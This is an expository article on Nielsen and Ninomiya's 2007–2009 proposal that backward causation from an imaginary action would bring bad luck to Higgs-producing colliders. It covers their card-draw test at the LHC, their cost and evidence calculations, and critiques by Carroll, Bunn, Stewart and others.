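# Nielsen and Ninomiya's Proposal to Test for Influence from the Future at the Large Hadron Collider

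## The theory that nature avoids histories with many Higgs particles

Between 2007 and 2009 two theoretical physicists, Holger Bech Nielsen of Copenhagen's Niels Bohr Institute and Masao Ninomiya of Kyoto's Yukawa Institute, argued that future events may influence past ones and that the Large Hadron Collider, a new particle accelerator near Geneva, could reveal this influence. In their theory, histories in which machines produce large numbers of Higgs particles are improbable, so an accelerator capable of producing them should meet with bad luck before it can do so. They proposed testing this by drawing a card at random, with a very small probability of drawing one that required the accelerator to be restricted or closed. Both men had solid reputations. Nielsen was among the originators of string theory, and a well-known theorem about simulating particles on a lattice bears both their names.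 Nielsen and Ninomiya (2008) call their own model "extremely unlikely to be true" in *Test of Effect from Future in Large Hadron Collider*.

### The colliders and the Higgs particle in 2007

The Higgs particle belongs to the field that gives other elementary particles their mass. Theorists predicted it in the 1960s, but by 2007 nobody had found it. Finding it was a main purpose of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was completing in a ring 27 kilometres around. The design energy was 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts) per collision, according to Physics World's *LHC will switch on in May 2008, says CERN*. In June 2007 CERN dropped a low-energy run planned for that autumn and winter and set the start for May 2008, citing accumulated small delays and a magnet assembly that had failed a pressure test (CERN 2007).

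Congress had already cancelled a larger machine, the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in Texas, in October 1993. It would have reached 40 TeV, nearly three times the energy of the LHC, as its historians Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb note. Before the cancellation, builders had dug almost 15 miles of a planned 54-mile ring and spent about $2 billion, according to Physics Today's *What's left of the Superconducting Super Collider?* (2009).

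### An action with an imaginary part

In this theory, a history is one complete course of events in the universe, past and future together. Physical theories assign every history a number called the action, from which the laws of motion follow. In Richard Feynman's version of quantum mechanics, every conceivable history contributes an arrow of the same length, and the action S sets the arrow's direction. In symbols, the arrow is exp(iS), with S in units of Planck's constant. To find a probability, one adds the arrows head to tail and squares the length of the result. For most histories, a slight change in the course of events turns the arrow a long way, so the arrows of neighbouring histories cancel. Arrows reinforce one another only where a slight change leaves the action almost the same, and those histories are the ones that obey the ordinary laws of motion.

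A great many histories obey them. A thrown ball may follow any of countless lawful paths, depending on how it left the hand, and physics normally takes such starting conditions as a separate input. Nielsen and Ninomiya wanted one formula to supply both. They let the action be a complex number, S = S_R + iS_I, so that the arrow becomes

exp(iS) = exp(iS_R) × exp(-S_I).

The real part S_R still turns the arrow and so yields the laws of motion. The imaginary part S_I changes the arrow's length. Squaring that length gives each history that obeys those laws a probability proportional to exp(-2S_I), so histories with a low S_I are more likely. *Complex Action, Prearrangement for Future and Higgs Broadening* (Nielsen and Ninomiya, 2007) compares the outcome to a universe under a leader who tries to make S_I as small as possible.

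Nielsen and Ninomiya present the complex action as the removal of an assumption. They argue that the arrow exp(iS) is a complex number anyway, so it is odd to insist that S be real. But a real action guarantees that the probabilities of all outcomes keep adding up to one. A complex action does not, so their earlier paper, *Future Dependent Initial Conditions from Imaginary Part in Lagrangian*, divides each probability by the total.

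S_I, like S_R, is an integral over all times, so an event in the next century contributes to a history's weight in the same way as an event in the Big Bang. If the weight depended only on the first moment of the universe, this would be an ordinary theory of initial conditions.

Suppose that a parliament is evenly split over whether to fund a collider, so that "yes" and "no" histories would otherwise be equally likely. If it votes yes, the machine makes N Higgs particles; otherwise, none are made. If each Higgs particle adds a fixed amount s to S_I, the ratio of the probability of a yes to that of a no is C^N, where C = exp(-2s). *Search for Effect of Influence from Future in Large Hadron Collider* (Nielsen and Ninomiya, 2007) gives this form for histories with and without the machine. If C = 0.99, ten Higgs particles lower the chance of a yes from 50 to about 47 per cent, and a thousand lower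 it to about 1 in 23,000.

The members of the parliament vote for ordinary reasons, and each step obeys the laws of motion, with no signal travelling back from the future. But among the histories that obey those laws, nearly all the weight lies with those in which the members' reasons lead to a no vote. This is what Nielsen and Ninomiya mean by backward causation, which they distinguish from foresight. The 2008 paper uses foresight to explain why people gather in a hall before a concert, even though this looks like a future event arranging the past: somebody planned and announced the concert, and the audience remembered the announcement. Only an arrangement that no plan, memory or evolutionary history can explain would count as evidence for the theory.

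Nielsen had pursued the idea for more than a decade, at first in a milder form. *Influence from the Future*, which he wrote with Froggatt in the mid-1990s, let the future act only through the constants of nature, with the same effect at every place and time. From that they predicted the masses of the top quark (173 GeV, or billion electronvolts) and the Higgs particle (135 GeV, give or take 9). Unlike the imaginary action, an influence of that sort cannot favour or hinder any particular machine.

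### Why daily life shows no such effect

Taken at face value, the theory implies a world full of strange coincidences that all lower S_I. Nielsen and Ninomiya concede that it would be immediately falsified unless these coincidences were strongly suppressed, and they offer three exemptions.

A freely moving particle adds to S_I in proportion to its proper time, the time that a clock travelling with it would show. Massless particles such as photons add nothing because their proper time is always zero. Slow particles that are neither created nor destroyed, such as the electrons and protons of ordinary matter, have proper time that passes at the same rate as time in their surroundings. They therefore add the same amount to S_I in every history, which doesn't affect the relative probabilities of the histories. Since the present universe consists mostly of these two kinds of particle, thinly spread,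 Nielsen and Ninomiya expect the hot early universe to dominate S_I. The selection of a history would then look to later observers like the choice of a special starting state, from which Nielsen and Ninomiya hoped to derive the second law of thermodynamics, the steady growth of disorder.

The remaining exemption is for fields whose terms have coefficients with the same phase, or direction in the complex plane. The action is calculated from a Lagrangian, a formula with a term for each way a field can move or interact, and in the new theory each term has a complex coefficient. For quarks and electrons, one can redefine the field so that the coefficients of its motion and mass terms have the same phase. Every term also contains the field exactly twice. A formula with that property equals zero whenever the field obeys its equation of motion, so its imaginary part is zero too.

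The exemption for slow particles did not cover protons in the Intersecting Storage Rings (ISR), an older collider at CERN that kept them circulating for days at close to the speed of light. Fast-moving clocks run slow, so those protons aged less than protons at rest. According to the theory, the ISR should have had trouble getting funded or staying in operation, but it had none. To "rescue our model, which is already falsified by ISR", Nielsen and Ninomiya assume in the 2007 proposal that magnetic monopoles exist.

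The rescue relies on monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, and on a relation that Paul Dirac found between electric and magnetic charge. The unit of electric charge, e, multiplied by the unit of magnetic charge, g, must be a whole multiple of 2π. Since g equals a flux of a real field, it is a real number, so e must be real too. That removes the imaginary part from the electromagnetic term of the Lagrangian, and Nielsen and Ninomiya expect a similar argument to hold for the fields behind the nuclear forces. Quarks are already exempt for a separate reason, so a stored proton no longer matters. The deduction is reasonable, but nobody had observed a monopole, and Nielsen and Ninomiya introduced it because the accelerator record contradicted their theory. The 2007 proposal calls it a "very mild speculation", while the earlier paper called it a "crutch".

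### Why the Higgs particle would be different

None of these restrictions applies to the Higgs particle. It has mass, and collisions create it and decay destroys it, so the number of Higgs particles differs from one history to another. It does not transmit a force as photons do, so Dirac's relation does not restrict its coefficients. No redefinition of the field can align its motion term with its mass term. Its Lagrangian also contains a term with the field to the fourth power beside terms with the field squared, so the total does not vanish when the field obeys its equation of motion. Nothing forces the imaginary part of the remainder to be zero.

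This reasoning does not determine whether a Higgs particle raises or lowers S_I. Nielsen and Ninomiya infer the sign from the scarcity of Higgs particles. If Higgs particles made a history more probable, the universe should be full of them, and it is not. The whole prediction of bad luck for Higgs-producing machines depends on this argument, since the opposite sign would give them unusually good luck. In the 2008 paper, Nielsen and Ninomiya admit that it "may only be a weak argument".

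A first calculation, in the 2007 proposal, gave an exponent of around 100 for a single Higgs particle, enough to forbid even one that lived out its normal life. But an older CERN collider, LEP, might already have made a few, so Nielsen and Ninomiya concluded that Higgs particles would instead decay unusually early, "by prearranged accident". This would reduce the penalty for each particle to a factor of a hundred or less. A few could then exist, but a machine that made many should still stop. Early decay would also broaden the range of energies at which experimenters see the particle, and they can check this prediction without having to judge whether anyone was lucky or unlucky.

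### How strong the effect would be

That calculation ignores the rest of the universe. Under deterministic laws, fixing what happens at one moment fixes what happens at every other moment, and each moment contributes to S_I. A history with few Higgs particles in Geneva may have unfavorable contributions from the Big Bang, or from ten billion years in the future. The 2008 paper treats these other contributions as random noise and examines whether a collider's contribution could be detected above it.

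Nielsen and Ninomiya divide space and time into cells the size of a Higgs particle, about 10^-26 seconds in each of the four dimensions (with distance measured by the time light takes to cross it). The universe measures about 10^17 seconds in each dimension, so one cell is a fraction (10^-43)^4 = 10^-172 of the whole. The sum of random contributions grows as the square root of their number, so an ordinary event in one cell amounts to 10^-86 of the total noise.

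However, Nielsen and Ninomiya suggest a way the effect could be larger. The real part of the coefficient in the Higgs mass term is far smaller than theory suggests it should be, which is known as the hierarchy problem. Whatever mechanism keeps it small might not affect the imaginary part, which could then be at the Planck scale, the energy at which gravity becomes as strong as the other forces. The imaginary part would then exceed the real part by a factor of (10^19 GeV / 100 GeV)^2 = 10^34. Even so, the signal would fall short by 52 orders of magnitude.

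Nielsen and Ninomiya then lower their estimate of the noise. They count only the Earth, since distant galaxies have little to do with the outcome of a card game or a vote, and they give each Higgs particle the volume of an atom because events on Earth take place among atoms. They also assume a longer life for the particle, about 10^-21 seconds, and replace the age of the universe with a few years, roughly the time in which a tiny disturbance might grow into a political decision. These changes lower the threshold to about a thousand Higgs particles.

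The paper gives the ratio of an atom's volume to the Earth's as 10^-45. An atom is about 10^-10 metres across and the Earth about 10^7, so the ratio should be 10^-51. Correcting the arithmetic multiplies the later thresholds by a thousand.

| What competes with the Higgs particles | Particles needed, from the paper's figures | Particles needed, with the volume ratio corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The whole universe over its whole age | 10^52 | 10^52 |
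| The Earth, with atom-sized and longer-lived Higgs particles | 10^7.5 | 10^10.5 |
| The same, over a few years only | 10^3 | 10^6 |

The spread between the rows matters more than the slip. The adjustments are judgements about what to count, and together they change the answer by 46 to 49 orders of magnitude. Nielsen and Ninomiya acknowledge "huge uncertainties even in the logarithm" and say they cannot claim that the model would stop the LHC, even if it is right in principle.

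The same paper raises an alternative that would not threaten the LHC. Protons and neutrons, which are baryons, slightly weaken the Higgs field around them and so act like a tiny negative quantity of Higgs particles. Each has about 10^-10 of the effect of a Higgs particle but lasts about 10^38 times as long, so destroying one baryon would have the same effect as making 10^28 Higgs particles. Some theorists had speculated that SSC collisions might be energetic enough to destroy baryons. If so, this estimate would make the SSC's cancellation a necessity rather than a borderline effect. The LHC would presumably destroy no baryons. The authors add that the SSC would presumably have destroyed none either, in which case the alternative would not explain its cancellation.

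### The cancelled American collider as evidence

The cancellation of the SSC is the only observation that Nielsen and Ninomiya offer as evidence that Higgs-producing machines have bad luck. The SSC would have been the first machine to make Higgs particles on a large scale, but Congress stopped it after a quarter of the tunnel had been built. The 2007 proposal calls this "almost a remarkable piece of bad luck", and the 2008 paper calls it "weak experimental evidence".

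Nielsen and Ninomiya also estimate the danger to the LHC. If the theory is true, the critical strength of a machine must lie above that of the Tevatron, the American collider that was running undisturbed with 1 TeV in each beam, and below that of the SSC, with 20 TeV. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between the two and find a chance of ln 7 / ln 20, or about two thirds, that the critical strength lies below the LHC's 7 TeV. If the rate of collisions matters more than their energy, the outlook for the LHC is worse, because its planned rate was ten times that of the SSC.

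The SSC's cancellation came before the theory and is used to set its unknown threshold, so it cannot also count as a successful prediction. It also has an ordinary explanation. *Superconducting Super Collider project cancelled*, an entry in CERN's timeline, attributes the vote to concern over rising costs. Nielsen and Ninomiya (2009), in *Card game restriction in LHC can only be successful!*, suggest that the collapse of the Soviet Union may have contributed by ending the rivalry that made such machines seem worth the money. On their theory, that collapse could itself be part of how nature avoided making Higgs particles. A theory that can accommodate so large an event gains little support from any particular cause of the SSC's end. Nielsen (2015), in *Influence from Future, Arguments*, still lists the SSC's bad luck, along with the LHC's "too little bad luck", in support of a revised theory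 that disfavours the square of the Higgs field.

Nielsen and Ninomiya saw part of the difficulty early on. They wrote in their paper on the complex action that the bad luck could act centuries before anyone started building a collider, by extinguishing a society that would have taken to building accelerators, and nobody would ever notice. It is also unknown how many colliders the world should have had without the effect, or how often legislatures abandon expensive projects for no deeper reason. Drawing a card avoids that problem because the composition of the deck is known.

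## Nielsen and Ninomiya's case for letting a card decide

Nielsen and Ninomiya made the same core case for a card draw in three papers between 2007 and 2009. If their theory is true, some misfortune will stop the LHC whether or not anyone draws a card. A card that stopped it would do less damage than an explosion or a political collapse, and would leave less room for argument about the cause. If the theory is false, the draw will almost certainly do no harm. They also argued that whenever a collider reaches a new energy or makes a new type of particle, physicists should recheck principles that have held so far, including the principle that the future does not influence the past.

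### The deck

*Search for Future Influence from L.H.C* (2007), the journal version of Nielsen and Ninomiya's first proposal, describes a large, well-mixed stack of cards. Most cards read "use L.H.C. freely". A very small fraction carry restrictions, such as a limit on the beam energy or on the luminosity (the rate of collisions), a later start, or permission to make only ten Higgs particles. One card may require the LHC to be closed. In an interview for University Post's *God shuffles the cards for CERN*, Nielsen suggested that CERN's director general, Rolf-Dieter Heuer, should draw the cards under a contract made beforehand. A rare combination would limit the LHC to the Tevatron's energy.

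In the theory, influence from the future affects the draw just as it affects a parliament's vote, because a free card leads to many Higgs particles and a restriction card to few. If the effect is strong enough, a restriction card that would normally come up once in a million draws becomes the likely result.

### When a draw would reduce the expected loss

The 2007 proposal treats the draw partly as insurance. Its calculation uses four quantities:

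- r is the probability that the theory is true, in which case something is certain to stop the LHC.
- a is the probability that an ordinary failure stops the LHC without any influence from the future.
- p is the probability of the close card, which the organisers can choose.
- d is the extra damage from an ordinary failure, beyond the loss of the LHC itself, in units of the LHC's cost.

Nielsen and Ninomiya suggest a d of about 10, since an explosion might kill people. The loss is 1 unit from a card ordering closure and d + 1 units from an ordinary failure.

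If the theory is false, the expected loss is p + a(d+1). If it is true, the LHC stops for certain, and only the manner of stopping remains open. Nielsen and Ninomiya assume that the card and the ordinary failure keep the relative probabilities they would have had anyway, p to a. The card therefore does the stopping with probability p/(a+p), and an ordinary failure does it with probability a/(a+p). For small r, a and p, the total expected loss is

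C = p + a(d+1) + r × [p + a(d+1)]/(a+p) = (p + a(d+1))(1 + r/(a+p)).

Raising p makes it likelier that CERN closes a good machine for nothing. But if the theory is true, it also replaces an expensive failure with a cheap one. To find the best balance, write x for a + p. The loss becomes x + ard/x, plus terms that do not depend on p, and this is smallest when x equals the square root of ard. The best probability for the close card is therefore

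p = -a + sqrt(ard).

This is positive only if r is greater than a/d. Below that threshold, the draw costs more than it saves, and Nielsen and Ninomiya accept that the only reason to hold it would be to test the theory. They write that above the threshold it would be "uneconomic and unethical not to perform our card game".

Suppose that d = 10, an ordinary failure has a probability of 10^-7, and the theory has a probability of 10^-6. The best p is then about 9 × 10^-7. The draw cuts the expected loss from 12.1 to 4 millionths of the LHC's cost, or from about 40,000 to 13,000 Swiss francs if the LHC cost 3.3 billion francs, the figure Nielsen and Ninomiya use. But 10^-7 is a very optimistic failure probability for a new and complicated machine. If the probability of an ordinary failure is 1/100, the draw is worthwhile only if r, the theory's probability, exceeds 1/1,000, which is high for a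 theory that Nielsen and Ninomiya themselves consider extremely unlikely.

Someone who gave the theory a 1/100 chance of being true, with the same a and d, should want the close card to have a probability of about 1/46. That would be good insurance, but drawing the card would prove little, because a card that common could easily come up by chance. Nielsen and Ninomiya called for an urgent and honest estimate of a before anyone settled the rules.

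### How rare the card should be

The card needs to be rare to serve as evidence. People could blame an ordinary failure on a diplomatic accident, but drawing a single special card from two million could in practice be explained only by a card magician's trick or a theory like theirs. To choose a value for p, Nielsen and Ninomiya borrowed the standard for discovering the Higgs particle. Particle physicists announce a discovery when a signal stands five standard deviations, or five sigma, above the background. The 2007 proposal puts the probability of such a signal arising by chance at 5 × 10^-7. If physicists search ten ranges of mass, the probability of a false signal in at least one of them is ten times higher, 5 × 10^-6, or 1 in 200,000. Nielsen and Ninomiya suggest this figure for p. This sets the same false-alarm rate for both discoveries, although how convincing either result should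 be also depends on how probable the claim was beforehand.

With this p, the draw costs an average of about 17,000 francs if the theory is false (5 × 10^-6 times 3.3 billion francs). Nielsen and Ninomiya calculate that the draw repays this sum if rd exceeds p and an ordinary failure is less likely than drawing the card. With d = 5, the first condition requires only that the theory have more than a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

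The condition on ordinary failures is much harder to meet. If a = 1/100 and the theory is true, a card with probability p = 5 × 10^-6 would stop the LHC only about once in 2,000 times. In the other cases the director general would draw a free card, and an ordinary failure would then stop the machine. Nielsen and Ninomiya warn that if p is too small, CERN remains exposed to ordinary failures, which are more damaging than a stop ordered by a card. A rarer card would be stronger evidence if drawn, but it would also be less likely to be drawn if the theory is true.

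### Milder restrictions and different sources of chance

Nielsen and Ninomiya (2008), in *Test of Effect from Future in Large Hadron Collider*, argue that a test hardly requires closing the LHC. They propose a total probability of about 4 × 10^-6 for all restrictions, again based on the five-sigma standard, and make mild restrictions more likely than severe ones. The probability of drawing a card is proportional to X^α, where X is the fraction of the full beam energy the card permits and α is around 1 or 2. With α = 2, only about one restriction in eight would hold the LHC below half its full energy. No card needs to restrict the LHC to below the Tevatron's level, since the Tevatron was running undisturbed.

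This grading would also let the draw measure the effect. Suppose that the theory is true and that the effect sets in above a critical energy of half the LHC's full energy. Histories in which the drawn card allows more than that would then have little weight. Among the remaining cards, those with limits just below the critical energy are the most numerous, so the drawn card's limit would probably be fairly close to it. With α = 2, the card would on average allow about three quarters of the critical energy, and with α = 10 more than nine tenths. Cards that combine limits on energy, luminosity and running time in different ways could show which of these matters most. Stewart (2007) analysed another variant, a repeated draw, in *An iterated search for influence from the future*.

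In their 2008 paper, Nielsen and Ninomiya also propose using several sources of chance, including freshly shuffled cards, cards shuffled long ago, and quantum random numbers generated either just before the decision or well in advance. Each source would get a share of the small total probability of a restriction. A restriction from a quantum generator would refute any version of the theory in which the future acts only through the starting state of the universe and leaves quantum outcomes truly random. If the restriction came from cards shuffled long ago, it would rule out any version in which the influence reaches only a short way back in time. Nielsen and Ninomiya suspect that they would learn very little about how the influence works, since a single restriction would come from only one source.

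If a restriction were drawn, it would cut the beam energy by an average fraction of 1/(α+2), or a quarter if α = 2. Nielsen and Ninomiya multiply this by a one-in-a-million chance of drawing any restriction and a machine cost of 2 to 3 billion francs, and put the average cost of the draw near 100 francs. Those inputs give 500 to 750 francs, and the paper's own probability of 4 × 10^-6 would give 2,000 to 3,000. These sums are all trivial beside CERN's budget, so the error does not weaken the argument.

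Milder cards also make the draw easier to justify as insurance. If the drawn card sacrifices a quarter of the LHC's value instead of all of it, then with a = 1/100 and d = 10 the threshold for r in the 2007 formula falls from 1/1,000 to about 1/4,300. But the 2007 formula assumes that a stop is certain if the theory is true, whereas the estimate from the beam energies put the probability at only two thirds. Replacing r with two thirds of r raises the threshold to about 1/2,900.

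### A draw that "can only be successful"

The 2009 paper presents either result of the draw as good news, and Nielsen told University Post that "in one way, everyone wins". If the director general draws a free card, CERN can run the LHC without restriction and gains an argument against the theory at almost no expense. If a restriction comes up, CERN loses some of the machine's performance but discovers backward causation. Nielsen and Ninomiya think this might count as a greater discovery than the Higgs particle or supersymmetric partners, the hypothetical companions of the known particles. Under a mild restriction, the LHC would probably still find the Higgs particle, only more slowly.

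Nielsen and Ninomiya concede that the draw could turn out badly in one case, where a restriction card comes up by chance although their theory and every other theory of backward causation are false. CERN would then lose some use of its machine and come to believe something false about nature. Nobody would notice the mistake at first, so even this outcome would look like a success. For that reason they claim only that the draw will seem successful "initially at least", and they recommend a p small enough to make the bad case very unlikely.

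Nielsen and Ninomiya also consider why anyone should draw a card if, under their theory, the LHC would be stopped anyway. They answer with the example of the SSC. If that collider had been closed by a random draw with a known and tiny probability, its closure would now be strong evidence for the theory. Instead, people can attribute the closure to ordinary causes.

Nielsen and Ninomiya restate the case in *Backward Causation in Complex Action Model* (2010) and add an argument from quantum mechanics. Bell's theorem limits how closely measurements on two separated particles can agree under any theory that rules out faster-than-light influences and leaves experimenters free to choose what they measure. Actual measurements can exceed that limit. If the future can influence the past, this does not require a faster-than-light signal, because an influence can travel slowly from one particle into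 the future and then back in time to the other. Nielsen and Ninomiya conclude that physicists should look for prearranged events at every new accelerator. The argument gives some reason to take theories of backward causation seriously, but it applies to any such theory and gives no reason to expect bad luck for machines that make Higgs particles.

### Why an ordinary failure would convince less

In their 2009 paper, Nielsen and Ninomiya define the "miraculocity" of a failure with probability f as -ln f, and use it to compare a card with an ordinary failure as evidence. In their theory, an ordinary failure results from a series of small, unremarkable accidents. Their examples are a drunk watchman, too much resistance in a connection between superconducting cables, and an accident in the difficult part of the tunnel under the Jura mountains. The probabilities of independent accidents multiply,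 so their logarithms add, and -ln f measures roughly how many such accidents the failure requires. A one-in-a-million event has a miraculocity of 13.8, and a one-in-a-hundred event has 4.6. If the theory is true, the LHC will most likely stop in whichever way has the lower miraculocity.

The organisers know the miraculocity of a card exactly, because they built the deck. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for an ordinary failure. Nielsen and Ninomiya therefore treat -ln f as uncertain, with a bell-shaped distribution centred on -ln f0 and a spread of s. The expected probability of an ordinary failure is then

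f0 × exp(s^2/2).

If f0 = 10^-6 and s = 3, the spread of 3 in the logarithm means that the true probability could easily be 20 times higher or lower than the central estimate. These errors do not cancel, because the higher value is 19 millionths above the estimate and the lower one is less than one millionth below it. Over the whole distribution, the expected probability is about 9 × 10^-5, or 90 times the central estimate. The miraculocity therefore falls from 13.8 to 9.3, while that of a card with a probability of 10^-6 stays at 13.8.

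The calculation matches common sense. When a machine that experts thought almost certain to work breaks down, most people conclude that the experts were too confident. Nobody can revise the odds of a fair and properly supervised draw that way. This is the strongest argument for using a card, and it holds for any theory that predicts mysterious bad luck.

Nielsen and Ninomiya then assign this extra confidence a value proportional to the miraculocity of whatever stops the LHC. If p is very small, raising it increases the expected value of this confidence, because influence from the future, if the theory is true, would then act more often through the card. But the benefit is multiplied by r, so it is small if the theory is improbable. They acknowledge that if the theory is false, the draw only adds to the risk that the LHC will fail.

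### What would count against the theory

According to the 2007 proposal, a free card would falsify the theory "unless a seemingly accidental stopping of LHC occurs". The exception is necessary because an ordinary failure may be much more likely than drawing a card that restricts the LHC. Everyone would also have to wait to see whether the LHC ran, so the draw alone could not refute the theory.

Even successful running would be weaker evidence than this statement suggests. If the LHC has a two-thirds chance of being stopped when the theory is true, it still has a one-third chance of running normally. A free card followed by normal running at full energy would reduce the odds on the theory only by a factor of about three. Nielsen told University Post that a working LHC would kill the theory psychologically but not logically.

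Nielsen (2010), in *Remarkable Relation from Minimal Imaginary Action Model*, set a more definite limit. After an accident in the tunnel, CERN was running the LHC at half its design energy for safety. Nielsen supposed that the effect had caused this, and estimated that the LHC would have made about 300,000 Higgs particles in 18 months at full energy. He used this figure as his estimate of the number at which the effect becomes noticeable.

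The effect also depends heavily on the choice of deck. Nielsen considers an ordinary pack in which a black card stops the LHC and a red card lets it run. If running would produce 300,000 Higgs particles, the chance of a black card rises from 50 to 73 per cent. He notes that the effect is harder to see when the starting odds are unequal. By the same formula, 300,000 Higgs particles would raise the chance of drawing a 1-in-200,000 card to only about 1 in 74,000, and it would take some 3.7 million to give that card an even chance.

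The LHC could therefore test the theory by running, whatever card was drawn. Nielsen wrote that if it made appreciably more than 300,000 Higgs particles, "we should essentially consider it a falsification of our model", but added that one could still raise the number a little to fit the result.

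## Objections to the theory and the test, and the collider's record

The proposal reached a wide audience in October 2009, when Dennis Overbye wrote an essay about it for the New York Times. CERN was still repairing the LHC after an accident. Nielsen told the newspaper that "all Higgs producing machines shall have bad luck", a line that Physics Today repeated in *Does the Higgs boson not want to be found?* (2009). Overbye called the idea crazy and wrote that CERN "is not about to mortgage its investment to a coin toss", in a passage that *Playing Casino War with the universe* (2009) reproduces.

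Most physicists who responded online were hostile. In *Embarrassing Crackpottery*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, called the latest paper nonsense and noted that Ninomiya was an editor of the journal that had published the earlier ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote a parody, *A little experiment*, claiming that the universe found his blog so abhorrent that it had kept him from posting for a month. The physicist John Preskill replied to that post that he had not read the LHC papers, but that Nielsen's earlier work included a classic and a seminal result.

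Steven Nahn, an MIT physicist who worked on the LHC's CMS detector, objected in MIT News that before any particle was discovered, someone could have argued that its unknown properties would prevent its production, and would have been wrong each time. Nahn admitted that he had only skimmed the papers, which do give reasons for singling out the Higgs particle. But his charge that the reasoning is "a little circular" applies to the magnetic monopoles, which Nielsen and Ninomiya introduced because the known particles had caused no bad luck.

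### Carroll's qualified defence

Sean Carroll, a Caltech physicist whom Overbye had quoted, read the papers and concluded in *Spooky Signals from the Future Telling Us to Cancel the LHC!* that the theory was "crazy" but "not crackpot". He saw no real reason to give the action an imaginary part, and thought it contrived to choose a form that mattered only for the Higgs particle. He put the probability of the theory below one in a million. But he defended Nielsen and Ninomiya's method because they had started from a definite assumption and derived a prediction that could fail.

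Silagadze (2010) points out in *LHC card games* that imaginary parts appear in established physics. Julian Schwinger found one when he calculated how a strong electric field creates pairs of electrons and positrons, and another gives the probability that a particle tunnels through a barrier. Neither selects a history for the whole universe, and Silagadze accepts that Nielsen and Ninomiya use the imaginary part for a different purpose. These precedents therefore make the mathematics less strange but don't supply the missing motivation.

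Carroll also argued that the theory requires no signal from the future, at least in classical physics, because the exact present state already fixes everything that will happen. A rule that favours histories with few Higgs particles therefore also favours certain present states. Physicists already accept one restriction of this kind when they consider only histories that began with low entropy, or little disorder. But low entropy is a simple, large-scale property. Carroll finds the new rule strange because it depends on microscopic details that determine whether some matter will one day become a collider. If he is right, "backward causation" is partly a matter of description, and the predictions about cards and colliders stay the same.

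### Higgs particles made by cosmic rays

In a comment on Carroll's post, a reader, Jason Dick, objected that if the LHC could make Higgs particles, cosmic rays must have made them many times. Cosmic rays are protons and other nuclei from space, and because they hit particles at rest, they need about 10^17 electronvolts to match an LHC collision. CERN's 2008 safety review estimated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least this energy had struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes. For the visible universe, the review estimated the equivalent of about 10^31 programmes.

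These numbers do not directly refute the theory, because it depends on differences between possible histories. Cosmic rays arrive whether or not a government funds a collider, and the Higgs particles they produce add about the same amount to S_I in both cases, so their contributions cancel. Nielsen and Ninomiya argued similarly about the Higgs particles of the hot early universe, which they treated as common to all the histories being compared. The rate on Earth is also low. At 100,000 programmes in 4.5 billion years, cosmic rays provide the equivalent of one LHC programme every 45,000 years. Over the few years used in Nielsen and Ninomiya's most favourable estimate, they contribute about a ten-thousandth of a programme.

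The objection is still a difficulty for a theory that selects whole histories, because having slightly fewer natural accelerators, such as exploding stars, would prevent far more Higgs particles than not having the LHC. Nielsen and Ninomiya infer from the scarcity of Higgs particles that nature disfavours them, but by the same reasoning, the abundance of energetic cosmic rays counts against a strong effect.

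Dick also suggested that the theory should stop collisions from producing Higgs particles, not stop people from building the machine. In fact the formula implies both. Suppose that each Higgs particle multiplies a history's weight by C, and that this applies to quantum outcomes as well. A running collider then makes Higgs particles at C times the normal rate, and the combined weight of all histories in which it runs falls by a factor of

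exp(-N(1 - C)),

where N is the number of Higgs particles expected without the effect. If C = 0.99 and N = 300,000, the production rate falls by only 1 per cent, but the weight of the running histories falls by a factor of e^3000. An ordinary failure is far more likely than that, so the machine would still stop.

### What drawing the close card would prove

Ted Bunn, a cosmologist at the University of Richmond, argued in *Is the LHC doomed by signals from the future?* that the draw could not be a good test under any circumstances. The probability of the close card, p, must be larger than a, the probability of an ordinary failure. Otherwise, even if the theory is true, a fire or an earthquake is more likely to stop the LHC than the card is. But p must also be smaller than r, the probability that the theory is true, or chance remains the better explanation of a close card. Both conditions can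 hold only if r is greater than a. Physicists would have to think the theory more probable than all the ordinary disasters that could stop the LHC combined, and Bunn considered this "extremely far from being the case".

The assumptions in Nielsen and Ninomiya's own cost calculation lead to nearly the same conclusion. They give a probability of r × p/(a+p) that the theory is true and the close card comes up. The probability that the theory is false and the card comes up is almost exactly p. Dividing one by the other gives the odds on the theory after someone draws the close card:

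r/(a+p).

The p in the numerator has cancelled out, so once p is well below a, making the card rarer gains almost nothing.

With r = 10^-6 and Nielsen and Ninomiya's suggested p of 5 × 10^-6, drawing the close card leaves the theory at odds of 1 to 5 if ordinary failures are practically impossible, and about 1 to 10,000 if a = 1/100. Their later estimate that a true theory would stop the LHC with a probability of only two thirds lowers both figures by a third. The theory would therefore probably still be false, even after such an unlikely draw.

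If a is known exactly, an ordinary failure and the close card leave the same odds, r/(a+p). The advantage Nielsen and Ninomiya claim for the card comes entirely from uncertainty about a. Suppose a is equally likely to be 1/100 or one in a million. With the same r and p, the odds for the theory are about 1 to 12 after the close card and about 1 to 8,600 after an ordinary failure. The card is much better evidence because drawing it also suggests that ordinary failures were improbable, but it still leaves the theory less likely than not.

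The possibility of cheating weakens the test further. If there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that someone rigs the draw to produce the close card, even the best-case odds of 1 to 5 fall to about 1 to 100. Careful supervision could reduce this chance, but cheating would still matter unless the chance fell well below one in a million.

### Drawing a card every week

Stewart, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, doubted that physicists would obey a card that closed the LHC for good. In *An iterated search for influence from the future*, he considered a new draw each week, with a stop card that cancels only that week's run. He also divided ordinary failures into accidents, which can happen only when the LHC runs, and breakdowns in society, which can happen in any week, such as a war between CERN's member states. In his example, each kind of failure has a weekly probability of 0.0002, which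 works out to about one a century, and each week of running multiplies a history's weight by 0.9.

If the deck contains no stop cards, an accident or a breakdown ends the project after about 10 weeks on average. A history with 100 weeks of running keeps 1/38,000 of its original weight, so most of the remaining weight belongs to histories that end early. If 96 per cent of the cards are stop cards, the project lasts about 238 weeks. A breakdown is then about 25 times as likely to end it as an accident, because the LHC seldom runs.

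The effect is drastic but hard to detect from the cards drawn. Stewart proved that the expected number of stop cards exceeds the normal number by less than one, however long the project lasts. With his numbers and a deck in which half the cards are stop cards, the project lasts about 20 weeks. The expected excess is then a third of a card, while ordinary chance shifts the count by about two cards either way. A stronger influence would bias each draw more, but it would also end the project sooner, leaving fewer draws in which to detect the bias. Stewart called this "statistical cosmic censorship".

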